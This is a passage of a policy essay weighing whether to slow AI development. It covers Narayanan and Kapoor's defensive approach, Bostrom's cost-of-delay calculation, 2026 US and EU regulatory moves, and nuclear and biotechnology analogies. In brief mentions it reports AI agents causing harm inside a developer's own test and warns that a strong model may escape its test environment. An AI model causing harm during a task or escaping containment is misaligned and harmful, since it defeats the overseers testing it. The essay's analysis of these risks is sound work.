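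"AI as Normal Technology" favors strengthening defenses where attacks arrive. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. This approach applies Wildavsky's idea of resilience to software and overlaps with Buterin's defensive acceleration.

The July incident counts against the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that relies on slow adoption, because the agents caused harm from inside a developer's own test. But the economic damage was small, and other companies could learn from the incident, as the two would hope. Their approach is strongest where people can recover from the first failures. Most of the defences they recommend are also compatible with a slowdown, which would give people more time to install them.

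### The cost of waiting, counted in lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that delay could be deadly too. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than people might find ways to prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for an illness that is otherwise fatal. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would extend this to about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carries a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

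(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. The calculation also deliberately leaves out future generations, and it treats a small chance of an enormously long life as worth a large chance of dying now, a gamble few people would accept. Bostrom's later models give less weight to additional years, so their conclusions are more cautious.

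Bostrom's argument about timing is more useful. In its simplest version, about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by about a fortieth. For example, a 20% risk of catastrophe would have to fall to about 18%. He finds that the best delay is often between a few months and a few years. In many cases he favours moving quickly until such an AI exists and then pausing before its full release, because researchers would learn fastest from the real system. But a pause at that stage offers less protection if the danger can arise during testing, as it did at OpenAI.

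In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström classes Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. But effective accelerationists reject deliberate delay, whereas Bostrom often recommends it. Bostrom adds that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. He also says a pause could backfire by coming too early and discrediting later warnings, by moving the work to less careful countries, or by letting chips and methods improve so that progress is sudden when the pause ends.

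### What governments have done

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system.

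The government has therefore shown that it can stop a release quickly, which matters if a model is dangerous. But companies don't know what evidence would lead it to do so again, and The Information reported in early November that officials were refusing to share information about the framework. The European Commission's guidance on precaution requires measures to be proportionate and consistent, and nobody outside the government can check whether a secret standard is either. Amodei's proposal would also let the government block models, but through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

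The EU wrote its rules early and then postponed some of them. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties concern how people use AI, so the delay has little direct effect on the race to build stronger models. But it gives employers and others more time to become dependent on systems they may later have to change.

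Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to do so immediately. Amodei warns that some forms of cooperation between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

### Is AI more like nuclear energy or biotechnology?

AI development, like a nuclear weapons programme, needs rare equipment. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and training the largest models takes data centres that are hard to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and include verification, because neither country trusts the other. The White House has taken a much smaller step by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

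The comparison with plutonium weakens once a model exists. A country needs new plutonium for every bomb, but a copied model works as well as the original and needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Competitors can also train their own models on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Willison (2026) quotes a call for a "crack down" on it. Inspectors also have a harder job, because undeclared plutonium is a clear warning, while an undeclared data centre might be training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

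Pausing AI would be more like not building new reactors than like closing existing ones. When Germany and Japan closed reactors, they lost electricity they were already using. During an AI pause, people could keep using today's models and would lose only the improvements, whose value is much harder to estimate. The deaths that followed the reactor closures are therefore a poor guide to the harm from slowing AI. Not building new reactors after Chernobyl left some countries relying on older, less safe ones, and a pause could similarly leave people with older models that are easier to misuse.

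Biotechnology is a better comparison for how AI can spread than for how it can be contained. A model file, like a laboratory method, can reach thousands of people who need little equipment to use it. But biologists in the 1970s could work with weakened bacteria and still learn what they wanted to know. A weak AI model is safer to study but may reveal little about a strong one, and a strong one may escape the test environment.

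Society would lose little by giving up AI help with weapons, as with mirror bacteria, since very few people have a legitimate need for such help. It would lose much more from a general pause in AI development, because no safer technology offers everything that stronger AI might. A pause would also face strong resistance, since AI companies have investors, employees and customers who expect better models every few months.
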